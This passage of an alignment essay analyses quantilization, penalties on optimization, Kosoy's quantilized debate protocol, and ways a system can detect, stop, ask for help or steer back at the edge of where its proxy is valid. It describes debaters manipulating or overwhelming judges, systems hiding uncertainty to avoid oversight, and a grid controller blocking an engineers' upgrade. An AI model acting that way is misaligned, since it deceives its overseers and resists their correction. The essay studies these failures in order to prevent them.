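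Whether this inequality gives a tighter bound than the quantilizer's guarantee depends on how the errors are spread. In the example of the thousand plans, the average squared error is 12,544, so the inequality limits the overestimate of a 0.1-quantilizer to √(10 × 12,544), or about 354. The quantilizer's own bound is 112, which equals the actual overestimate. If the proxy instead overrated every plan by 11.2, the actual overestimate would be 11.2. The inequality would then give a bound of about 35, while the quantilizer's bound would still be 112.

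The policy that maximizes U with a chi-squared penalty resembles a quantilizer. It gives zero probability to every action whose score is below some cutoff λ, and multiplies the base probability B(a) of each remaining action by (U(a) − λ)/β. This multiplier, called the density ratio, rises linearly with the score, whereas a quantilizer's is constant above the cutoff and a KL penalty's rises exponentially. Huang and colleagues add a KL penalty to the chi-squared penalty for technical reasons, and prove that the density ratio then stays below roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. Under a KL penalty alone, it can reach roughly e^(R/β). If R/β is 10, the ratio stays below roughly 11 with the mixed penalty but can reach roughly 22,000 with KL alone. Huang and colleagues also show that direct preference optimization needs only a one-line change to use the mixed penalty.

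The same idea works without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how to choose among n sampled answers when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε be the square root of its average squared error under the base distribution. Let C be the *coverage* of some good policy that the system is trying to match, meaning the average density ratio of that policy. C is small if the base model already gives good answers fairly often. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most

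C/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n increases, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer whose reward-model score is far too high. With the best choice of n, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ε√C. If ε is 0.001 and C is close to 1, the shortfall is about 0.01, compared with a lower limit of about 0.001.

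Best-of-n does badly here because n sets both how thoroughly the system searches and how strongly it selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It uses n samples to estimate the cutoff λ for a given β, then draws new answers and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its score above the cutoff. More samples then make the method follow the chi-squared policy more closely without making it select more strongly. Its guarantee matches the best possible one up to a constant and doesn't get worse as n grows.

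In experiments on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method avoided this decline. However, the ideal β depends on ε and C, and a developer may not know either. Choosing q is difficult for much the same reason.

A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* observed that almost any sensible penalty is the best response to some adversary, so the choice of penalty should depend on which adversary best resembles the errors people face. A quantilizer is the best response to an adversary that can distribute a fixed average overestimate however it likes. The chi-squared penalty suits a limit on the average squared error. The KL penalty suits a limit on the average of the exponential of the error. That limit almost entirely rules out rare, enormous mistakes, so people worried about such mistakes have the least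 reason to rely on the KL penalty.

### When the proxy can also underrate actions

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that hidden costs are never negative. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) allows the proxy to miss benefits as well. He writes the goal V as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is the part of the goal it leaves out, and assumes only that I averages at least −k over human demonstrations.

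If I can never exceed some limit c, the guarantee becomes

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term appears because underestimates elsewhere can offset large overestimates in the average. If c is 10, the guarantee is lower by 10 at q = 0.5 and by 90 at q = 0.1. Quantilization is still the best strategy in this case.

If I is unbounded above and below, only imitating the demonstrations has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often, so an adversary can make the first arbitrarily bad and the second good enough to leave the demonstrators' average unchanged. If instead the proxy can underrate actions without limit but never overrates them by more than c, either maximizing U or imitation gives the best guarantee, and quantilization is an inferior compromise.

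These results depend on overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. A designer who can limit the average overestimate by itself, as in Taylor's condition, gets the original guarantee back, because underestimates can no longer offset overestimates. But this requires looking at individual errors in the demonstrations instead of comparing two averages.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that differed from the real aim:

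- In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being further to the right instead of for reaching the finish quickly.
- In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of for travelling forward and staying up.
- In Video Pinball, it was the game score, but Carey stipulated that the designer disliked a trick that scores points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

For each task, he ranked human demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction and trained a network to imitate them. In all three tasks, a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy exploited it and did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

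The theory guaranteed a useful result only in pinball, where the hidden part of the goal could never be positive. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while his networks only approximated one from a limited sample. The small sample may explain some of the disappointing results, since the top 1% of his 380 pinball games is about four games. The better result in Hopper came from 3,835 demonstrations. Leaning forward in Hopper also correlated with good performance among the human players, so the top of the ranking contained better examples to imitate.

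### Choosing q from evidence

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the strength of optimization from a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new examples from the same distribution. A designer who learns a proxy from people's ratings can hold back some ratings, measure the proxy's error on them, and calculate how large the true average error could plausibly be. This limit replaces k in Taylor's game, and the agent can optimize harder as the evidence improves.

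If the bound limits the average distance between U and V, the best policy is always a quantilizer. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* considers a different case, in which the agent has a range of estimates for each action's value and a bound on how much probability those estimates give to the truth. The best policy then sometimes excludes the highest-ranked actions, whose high scores come with very uncertain estimates. In the example of the thousand plans, choosing from the top 10% but leaving out the top 1% would give an average V of about 95, compared with −14 for the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. To do this, the agent would need to know that its estimates were unreliable for plans that score 120, and it can't learn that from a proxy that gives wrong scores with high confidence.

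A loose bound can stop a planner from acting even when acting would help. The post cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a digit classifier whose true error was about 1.8%. If a planner's bound on the average overestimate were also nine times too high, it would be about 100 instead of 11.2. No value of q would then guarantee a positive result, so the planner would do nothing, although even a random plan is worth 39.5 on average.

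Rare disasters make it hard to bound a proxy's average overestimate. A planner who tests 50 plans and finds no strange ones can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of plans are strange. To get a bound from this, the planner also needs to know how bad a strange plan could be, which the 50 tests don't show.

The post acknowledges that its method needs very reliable knowledge of people's values before it permits strong optimization. Until that knowledge is available, the method would restrict what a system could do, which would tempt the system's operators to bypass the method.

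## What quantilization leaves unsolved

Quantilization requires choosing q. In Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, *autocalibrated quantilized debate*, the debates themselves mostly determine it. A commenter who criticized the proposal thought that even a well-chosen q would not solve the main difficulties with Goodharting.

### Kosoy's protocol

Kosoy's main worry about ordinary debate is that a superintelligent debater might attack the judge's brain instead of persuading the judge. The right words might stop the judge from thinking rationally at all, and then it would be useless for an opponent to point out flaws. Kosoy calls such utterances "Lovecraftian", presumably after H. P. Lovecraft, whose horror stories often feature people who lose their minds over something they learn.

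Kosoy would guard against them by using quantilization, with the degree to which an utterance is Lovecraftian as the hidden cost. The designer then needs a base distribution that hardly ever produces such utterances, and she offers three candidates.

The first is the uniform distribution, in which every string of characters is equally likely. It is easy to define, but almost everything it produces is gibberish. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴²⁹ strings of 300 characters. Suppose about 10⁹⁰ are readable English. The quantilizer then needs a q of around 10⁻³³⁹ to usually produce readable text, and its guarantee allows a Lovecraftian string to become 10³³⁹ times as likely as under the uniform distribution. That is acceptable only if there are far fewer Lovecraftian strings than good arguments.

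Another candidate is a *bounded simplicity prior*, which favors utterances that short programs can produce without much computation. It relies on the assumption that such programs are unlikely to produce anything Lovecraftian. It also needs parameters that determine how much computation is too much, which Kosoy admits is a real weakness. She suspects that safety isn't very sensitive to their values, and hopes that a mature theory of AI, combined with brain science, could be used to set them to match the limits of human thought.

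Her third candidate is the distribution of what human debaters say, which a system would learn by imitation. This is the easiest to trust, since people have long argued with each other without any known utterance driving a listener insane. But a system may not be able to predict such complex behavior reliably.

### Letting debates choose q

Kosoy wants the debates to produce a description of a *pivotal act*, an action that would greatly reduce the danger from AI. Instructions for building a different AI system that is aligned would count. If q is too large, the debates are safe but too weak to produce such a description, and if it is too small, the debaters can produce Lovecraftian utterances. She expects a usable range in between, because describing a pivotal act should take less optimization than producing a Lovecraftian utterance.

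To find this range, developers would start with a value of q that is definitely safe and reduce it in small steps. At each value, the system debates whether moving to the next one is a good idea. They stop at the first value where the answer is no and use it for the debate about the pivotal act. If each step halves q, it falls from 1 to about one in a million after 20 debates.

The steps must be small enough not to skip the usable range. In the earlier example, where one answer in a thousand is good and one in a million is bad but defensible, moving straight from 0.1 to 0.000001 would turn a system that rarely finds a good answer into one that always gives a bad one.

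Kosoy argues that the debates would stop in time. Once the debaters are strong enough to find a good plan for AI risk, the side that wants to stop can present that plan and argue that it is better than reducing q again. At larger values of q, that side has no such plan, so the judge tells the developers to continue.

This is ingenious, but the debater who wants to stop has the harder task. That debater has to show an actual plan, which the opponent can pick apart, while the opponent can promise something better at the next step without showing it. The judge must then estimate how likely Lovecraftian utterances will be at a setting nobody has tried.

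If the judge wrongly decides to stop, the system is only weaker than it could have been, and developers can hold the debate again, but wrongly deciding to continue could be dangerous. There might be several chances to stop within the safe range, but the question hardly changes from one step to the next, so a judge who is misled by an argument for continuing will probably be misled by it again.

Running every debate could take too long, so Kosoy suggests a system that predicts the outcomes. She points out that predicting a yes or a no is much easier than predicting everything a person would say. But if the predictor learns from debates at cautious settings and developers then use it at less cautious ones, its predictions become a proxy for the ruling and may not generalize.

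Kosoy also notes that a quantilized debate is not exactly zero-sum, because the hidden cost comes on top of the judge's ruling, so designers would have to prevent the debaters from cooperating. She also worries about *daemons*, unintended agents that arise inside a learned system and pursue their own goals. To stop them from interfering with the computer around the learning system, she would quantilize that computer's actions too, which means calibrating at least two parameters. She acknowledges that very cautious settings might leave the predictor too weak to be useful.

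### The commenter's objection

The commenter accepted that developers could use quantilization in practice, but objected that it lets a system cross back and forth over the border of the valid region without defining where that border is. It also doesn't specify what the system should do as optimization approaches the border, such as shut down or ask for oversight.

Kosoy found this unclear, so the commenter listed the main difficulties. Designers have to define a proxy and a base distribution. They have to keep the system open to correction, so that it doesn't lock in its first proxy and base distribution forever. They also have to decide what happens when optimization leads outside the region where the proxy is valid. Calibrating q doesn't help with any of these problems, so the commenter asked why anyone would choose to improve q instead of working on them.

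The commenter thinks a more valuable use of debate could be to extend people's concepts to new situations the way people themselves would, which would make the proxy acceptable in more places. Developers would learn from how debates go near the edge of the current base distribution, then widen the distribution. Quantilization would help by sampling good debates that are slightly stranger than usual.

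The example of the thousand plans supports the commenter's priorities. With ten strange plans in the base distribution, the best q gives an average V of about 54. Removing five of them raises this to about 67, and removing nine raises it to about 85. With all ten gone, the planner can maximize U and get a V of 100. No value of q achieves that while the strange plans remain. But someone has to recognize the strange plans to remove them, which requires at least a rough idea of where the border is.

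### Which of Kosoy's replies succeed

Kosoy answered first that the proxy in debate is perfectly well-defined, because it is the human judge's ruling. She is right that every debate ends with a definite ruling, and without one there would be nothing to quantilize. But the commenter was asking where the ruling is a valid proxy for what people want. A kitchen scale that goes up to five kilograms still shows a number when someone puts ten kilograms on it. That number is well-defined but useless as a measure of the weight, so Kosoy's reply doesn't meet the objection.

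Kosoy used "Lovecraftian" to mean utterances that stop a judge from reasoning, but the commenter took the word to cover situations in which "good" is poorly defined. A calm, clear debate about whether to replace people with digital copies might leave the judge's reasoning intact while raising a question that people have not settled. A base distribution chosen to exclude mental attacks could still contain many debates like that.

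Kosoy's second reply was that she had already proposed base distributions. This partly succeeds, because the commenter thought that imitating human debaters would be acceptable if filters removed weird debates that nobody can judge reliably. But such a filter is a description of the border, which the commenter said was missing.

Even a crude filter would be useful. Suppose one human debate in a million badly misleads the judge, and a filter removes 90% of those debates along with 1% of the others. The base rate falls to about one in ten million, so the designer can reduce q to about a tenth of its size at the same level of risk. An imperfect definition of the border could therefore meet the commenter's demand.

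Kosoy replied that she considers corrigibility (accepting correction, modification and shutdown) an ill-posed concept. She said that each debate in her protocol is a separate transaction, and that nothing prevents people from modifying the system between debates. Within a debate, training gives the debaters no reason to resist changes, and quantilization would hinder any daemon that had such a reason.

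This is a good answer to the fear that the system would resist its operators, since debaters that earn their reward from a single ruling gain nothing by preserving themselves for the next debate. It is a weaker answer to the worry about locking in a proxy. People can revise the proxy and the base distribution, but the protocol includes no method for deciding when a revision is needed or which one would be an improvement. It sets out a procedure only for changing q, and the judge decides on that change after hearing from the system whose limits the decision would loosen.

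Finally, Kosoy thought that quantilization avoids the question of what to do outside the valid region. It makes such cases rarer than maximizing would, but a quantilizer that draws a plan from outside that region still carries it out. With q = 0.5, average V would rise from 53.7 to 73.7 if the system could recognize those plans and do nothing instead, which has a value of zero.

The commenter also claimed that adjusting the proxy and base distribution is strictly more general than adjusting q. Kosoy objected that an extreme q gives a maximizer that always chooses the same action, which no change of proxy and distribution could match. The commenter is right on this point. If we use the probabilities with which any quantilizer chooses its actions as a new base distribution, and give every action the same proxy score, then a quantilizer with any q reproduces those probabilities exactly, even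 if all the probability is on one action. But this has little practical value, because anyone who could write down that base distribution would already know what the maximizer would choose.

Kosoy concentrated on q because it is hard to determine, while there are concrete candidates for the proxy and base distribution. This division of the work is sensible, but the right q depends on how often the base distribution produces bad outcomes that score well, so a designer who doesn't understand the base distribution can't calibrate q either. Kosoy asked the commenter for a concrete way to attack the protocol, and several possible failures follow from the mathematics of quantilization.

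### Failures that people already produce

The quantilizer's guarantee is weak if the base distribution often produces bad outcomes. Ordinary bad judgement is more common in human speech than Lovecraftian utterances, which may be extremely rare. Suppose people who judge human debates accept a seriously bad answer 5% of the time, and these answers are among the most convincing. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 could then give a bad answer every time without violating its guarantee.

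Human debaters also include swindlers and demagogues. A system that imitates the full range of human debaters and then selects for winning will favor whichever ones win most often. Invented quotations and false accusations misled the judge in Google DeepMind's experiments, and people have long used both tactics. A designer who uses human debaters as a base distribution therefore needs evidence that harmful arguments of every kind are rare among them, which is much harder to establish than the absence of Lovecraftian ones.

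### Risks that multiply

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If a system makes n choices and quantilizes each one separately, the probability of any particular sequence of actions can rise by a factor of 1/q at every step:

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ (1/q)ⁿ × B(a₁, …, aₙ).

For a cost that depends on the whole sequence of n choices, the guarantee weakens from a factor of 1/q to (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1 and ten choices, that factor is ten billion.

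The alternative is to quantilize whole policies. The system ranks complete courses of action by their total proxy score and draws one from the top fraction q. This is a single choice, however many steps it contains, so the factor stays at 1/q. The earlier insulin example, in which low doses score higher but 20 in a row endanger the patient, shows the difference.

| Method | Average number of low doses | Chance of danger |
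|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Whole course quantilized, q = 0.5 | 11.8 | 1 in 520,000 |
| Whole course quantilized, q = 0.01 | 15.7 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Each dose quantilized, q = 0.5 | 20 | certain |

Quantilizing each dose separately with q = 0.5 gives the low dose every time, even though it never makes any single dose more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole course keeps the patient fairly safe but saves much less insulin.

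Quantilization leaves less room to optimize each choice as a task gets longer. Suppose a system makes one choice a day for a year, and its designers want no sequence of choices to become more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. If they divide this allowance evenly, each day's choice can become at most 1.27% more likely. The system could then do little each day beyond avoiding the worst 1.3% of its options. Quantilizing the whole year at once would use the same allowance more efficiently, but it requires a base distribution over entire years of behavior, for which people have far fewer examples.

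If each action does its own separate harm, the expected total harm is at most 1/q times the expected total under the base distribution, even when the system quantilizes every action separately. The factors of 1/q can multiply across actions when individually harmless actions are dangerous together.

Many quantilizers can together cause a failure even when each stays within its own limit. Suppose a bank fails if 50 of its 1,000 customers withdraw their savings on the same day. Each customer normally withdraws on 1% of days, independently of the others, so the bank typically sees about ten withdrawals a day and is safe. Now each customer uses a separate 0.1-quantilizer to manage their money, with a proxy that ranks withdrawal highest. Each quantilizer raises the probability of withdrawal to 10%, the most it can, so about 100 customers withdraw on the first day and the bank fails. A designer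 who checked the behavior of one customer at a time would have found nothing wrong.

Kosoy describes the hidden cost as a property of a particular utterance. If a single utterance does all the damage, a debate with ten utterances is at most ten times as risky as a debate with one. But a debater might also mislead a judge gradually, through a series of utterances that each seem ordinary. The designer would then have to quantilize whole transcripts or accept the much weaker guarantee.

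Small risks add up when people use a system often, even if quantilization doesn't increase them. If a Lovecraftian utterance has a base probability of one in a billion per debate and q is 0.001, quantilization can multiply that probability by at most 1,000, to one in a million. At one in a million per debate, the chance of at least one such utterance in a million debates is 63%.

The commenter's plan to widen the base distribution has a similar difficulty. If developers use the output of a 0.1-quantilizer as the next base distribution and do this five times, some outcomes could become 100,000 times as likely as they were at first, and the original guarantee would offer little protection. The plan depends on people checking the new debates properly in each round, which would give them new reasons to trust the wider distribution.

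### Base distributions learned by imitation

When a quantilizer uses a system that imitates people, its guarantee is based on that system's estimate of how often people take each action. Suppose that people would take some harmful action once in a billion times, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the designer expects a risk of at most one in ten million, but the guarantee only limits it to one in a hundred.

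Even a well-made imitator can make an error of this size. If someone starts with no idea how common an action is and then watches 10,000 demonstrations without seeing it, the standard Bayesian estimate of its probability is about one in 10,000. Lowering that estimate to one in a billion by observation alone would take about a billion such demonstrations.

Training does little to correct the error. Developers usually penalize a predictive model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Giving a probability of 0.0001 to an action nobody takes adds only about 0.0001 nats to the loss per prediction, while giving a probability of one in a billion to an action someone then takes results in a loss of 20.7 nats. Good predictors therefore leave some probability for things they have never seen, which is sensible for prediction but causes trouble when a system searches among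 those things for high scores.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) develops this problem for a system trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. In a situation without precedent, the imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to simple behaviors that the person would never choose. The system can then adopt those behaviors with little penalty. The paper uses algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, to show that such a penalty can't be relied on to control an advanced system.

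They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result could matter in practice, though they think current systems are too weak to fail exactly as the theory describes. Their result concerns KL penalties. A quantilizer's limit is stricter, but it is based on the same kind of learned distribution, so it is subject to the same overestimates.

This weakens Kosoy's reason for confidence in human debaters as a base distribution. People never produce Lovecraftian utterances, but an imitator trained on their debates might give such utterances a noticeable probability, especially in debates unlike any that people have held. The judge's ruling is also least reliable in those debates.

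### Safe settings may be too weak

For a quantilizer to be useful, the base distribution has to produce good answers often enough. Let g be the base probability of a good answer and b the base probability of a bad one that scores equally well, and suppose that everything else scores lower. If q is at least g + b, the system gives a good answer with probability g/q and a bad one with probability b/q. A designer who wants at least a 50% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of disaster needs

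100b ≤ q ≤ 2g.

Such a q exists only if good answers are at least 50 times as common as bad ones, which is a numerical version of Kosoy's assumption about debate.

The range of safe settings is narrowest for hard questions, which are the ones people most want help with. As questions get harder, g falls, because fewer of the things people say are good answers. But b needn't fall, because an utterance that overwhelms the judge would work whatever the question was. If one utterance in a trillion is Lovecraftian, the designer has plenty of room to choose a safe setting for an ordinary question that one attempt in a thousand answers well, but no room if the question is how to solve AI risk and only one attempt in a trillion succeeds.

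Kosoy remarks that the situation would be hopeless anyway if designing a Lovecraftian utterance were easier than solving alignment, but this doesn't quite remove the problem. People solve hard problems over years, by building on partial results and correcting mistakes, so a long research program may be able to produce a plan that is almost impossible to write in one attempt. Quantilized debates could help with the individual steps of such a program, where g is larger, but the program would then involve many choices, and their risks might multiply.

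Even if researchers find a safe and useful q, someone still has to keep to it. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* expected a constant temptation to let a system optimize slightly more. Each small increase would do little extra damage, so people might not notice that they had gone too far until it was too late. The commenter concluded that developers would also need a way to coordinate limits on optimization. Someone replied that a q derived from theory should be a little less tempting to change than one picked by hand.

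In the example of the thousand plans, operators might not notice. With q = 0.5, a user gets an ordinary plan 98% of the time, and these plans have an average V of about 75. With q = 0.2, the figures are 95% and about 90. Most users would therefore see better results with q = 0.2, although the strange plans make its overall average lower, at about 36 compared with 53.7 for q = 0.5. Someone who uses the q = 0.2 system ten times has a 60% chance of never getting a strange plan.

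Competition makes this worse. A company that keeps q at 0.5 would appear to offer an inferior product, and it would have trouble proving otherwise until a competitor's system chose a strange plan. If that plan were bad enough, it would also harm people other than the competitor and its customers.

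## What a system can do at the border

A quantilizer carries out whatever plan it draws, even if the proxy is unreliable for that plan. The commenter who criticized Kosoy's proposal named three other options for a system that notices when it is leaving the valid region. It could shut down, pause to ask for oversight, or return to the region. The commenter's preferred use of debate suggests a fourth option, enlarging the region.

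### Detecting the border

One way to detect the border is to train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that learn from the same human ratings but start from different random settings. The models will roughly agree on answers like the ones people rated, but their training doesn't ensure that they agree elsewhere. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 7, 7, 8, 7 and 8, and give a more unusual answer 2, 9, 12, 3 and 14. The unusual answer has the higher average, 8 compared with 7.4, but the wide spread suggests that it may lie beyond the border. A system that maximized the lowest of the five scores would choose the first answer.

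Larger reward models also withstand more optimization, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that developers can't always use them. Ensembles miss any error that all their members share. The members probably share many errors, because they learn from the same ratings and often start from the same language model.

Another method measures how far a situation is from the training data. A program turns each situation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates its distance to the nearest training example or to a boundary fitted around all of them. This can catch a situation that every reward model confidently scores wrong. But the size of the distance may not match how much the difference matters.

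Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent trained to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still avoiding enemies and jumping over gaps.

The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared rules for when to do this. An ensemble did no better than asking for help at random, and neither did SVDD, a method that fits a boundary around the training data. The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asked when it didn't give any action a high probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer a level went on. The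 second rule worked only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. Plaut suspects the more sophisticated detectors failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually study.

Language models seem to retain some information about when they are likely to be wrong. In another project that Plaut describes, researchers tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models fine-tuned for chat, these probabilities were poor estimates of how often the answers were right, but answers with higher probabilities were still more often correct, especially in more capable models. A model that assigned 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.85 would separate the two perfectly. However, multiple-choice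 questions are much simpler than the long tasks in which errors do the most damage.

Whichever method designers use, a detector is only an indirect measure of whether the proxy still works. If a system scores better when the detector flags nothing, the detector becomes a second proxy. Suppose a detector finds and removes nine of the ten strange plans in the running example. A planner who maximizes U still gets −1,000, because the remaining strange plan has the highest score. A 0.5-quantilizer's average V rises from 53.7 to about 73, because the remaining strange plan is only one of about 496 it might draw. An imperfect detector is therefore much more useful when optimization is weak.

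In debate, developers could likewise train a classifier to flag transcripts unlike those on which they had tested the judge. But if they penalized debaters for flagged transcripts, the debaters might learn to make misleading arguments in an ordinary style. Leaving the classifier out of the reward would help, unless developers then selected the debaters it flagged least often.

### Stopping

The simplest response to a warning is to stop. Plaut describes a test of this on 144 simulated tasks in which language models used software tools. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The researchers compared 12 models with and without instructions to quit in certain circumstances, for example when they couldn't rule out bad consequences for any next action. On average, the instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Telling the models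 only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

This is a good result for a measure that takes so little effort. But the researchers haven't yet tested whether a general reminder to be careful would work as well, and a language model's score is itself a proxy.

The main objection to stopping is that it isn't always safe. A self-driving car can't switch off on a highway, and a surgical robot can't stop halfway through an operation. Their designers have to provide a safe fallback, such as pulling over, that works in situations nobody foresaw.

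A system that always stops also learns nothing about the situations it avoids. Liaw and Plaut (2026) proved that an agent with a safe fallback can still learn how far its training carries over. The agent explores unfamiliar states only within a limited distance of familiar ones, and uses the fallback beyond that distance and wherever exploring has gone badly. Over time, its average shortfall from the best possible policy goes to zero. The proof assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that rewards change gradually with distance from familiar states. The second assumption excludes sudden failures such as deceptive alignment, which are among the main reasons to worry about the border.

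### Asking for help

Sometimes a system can't work out what to do from its training data. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with the robot's training, so it needs someone to tell it which is true.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that asks a mentor in such cases. The agent has a collection of *world-models*, which are complete hypotheses about what observations and rewards follow from its actions. It updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it does the following:

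1. It takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds some level β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. This worst-case reward is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get.
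4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's reward would exceed the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the best pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that a computer could recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action, is at least

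1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c is the second model's initial probability divided by w. No observation before E can count against the second model, so if β is high enough, the agent always takes it into account, and the pessimistic value of causing E is zero. Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

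The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be more than 99.99999% to keep the risk below 1%. Letting the mentor act for a long time at the start should help by raising w.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads is worth twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Under similar conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. A KL penalty for departing from an imitator can't ensure this. But some unprecedented events are good, such as the first cure for a disease, and the agent leaves those to the mentor too. The agent is also impractical to compute unless its collection of world-models is very simple.

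*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distance instead of world-models. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it throughout. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the agent's own.

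This is a demanding standard. By most standards in learning theory, 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is acceptable, since the error rate is only 0.1%. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 1,000 without a catastrophe is about 0.004%.

Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, following the advice for one while in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, for some constant L.

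Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the number of steps. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into small sections and chooses the right action in each independently. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

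The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a rule from a class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't catastrophic. The agent has to know the class but not the rule. It runs a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help if the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Let T be the number of steps and n the number of numbers that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee is

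- regret of at most T^(−1/(2n+1))
- at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions.

The regret and the share of steps with a question therefore both go to zero, but the bound on that share falls very slowly when n is large.

| Numbers describing a situation | Bound on the share of steps with a question, at a million steps | Steps needed for the bound to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 2 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
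| 10 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

These are worst-case bounds, so an actual system might ask much less often. But text and image embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't show that a system could ask rarely enough to be practical there. Plaut also points out that such proofs require the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which is unrealistic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same basic rule to settings where actions can permanently change what happens later.

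The main objection to asking for help is that the mentor may be wrong. Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they mean little if the mentor is unreliable. A surgeon supervising a robot will usually understand an unusual case better than the robot. But when a debate reaches a question nobody has considered before, asking for oversight just returns the question to people whose judgement is in doubt.

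A system could also hide its uncertainty to avoid oversight. Plaut accepts this, and intends his approach for training systems rather than for catching ones that are already misaligned. Designers can give a system a reason to ask for guidance by making it uncertain about its own objective.

### Going back inside

A system could instead steer back towards familiar situations. The commenter thought such a system might also try to prevent strange disasters, since those would take the world far outside the valid region. But they also expected it to oppose corrigibility.

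Suppose a system running a power grid loses 10 points for every hour the grid spends in an untested state. Engineers plan an upgrade that will put the grid in untested states for 100 hours. The system would avoid losing 1,000 points by preventing the upgrade, even if it earned no points for its own survival.

Designers could penalize only unfamiliar actions by the system itself and leave the state of the grid to the engineers. The system would then have no reason to prevent the upgrade, but it also wouldn't try to stop a disaster that someone else was causing. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event of the kind their theorem covers doesn't help their agent get reward. This gives some protection against the agent resisting correction, because if no such system has ever locked out its engineers, the agent probably gains nothing by doing so.

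Stuart Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* recommends staying out of unfamiliar situations. His example is a race of beings created to be willing slaves. Once they exist, there is no point in freeing them against their will, and it is unclear whether anyone should change what they want. It is much clearer that nobody should create them if robots without consciousness could do the same work. Armstrong would penalize any situation that separates the ideas behind a strong preference, as this one separates slavery from unwillingness. Other preferences can outweigh this default penalty, which he acknowledges favors the status quo.

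A commenter on the post argued that this caution follows from optimization itself, because overrating a situation is more dangerous than underrating it. Armstrong seems to have eventually agreed.

### Enlarging the region

A system that avoids everything unfamiliar never gets better at dealing with it. The commenter's plan to extend people's concepts through debate could change this.

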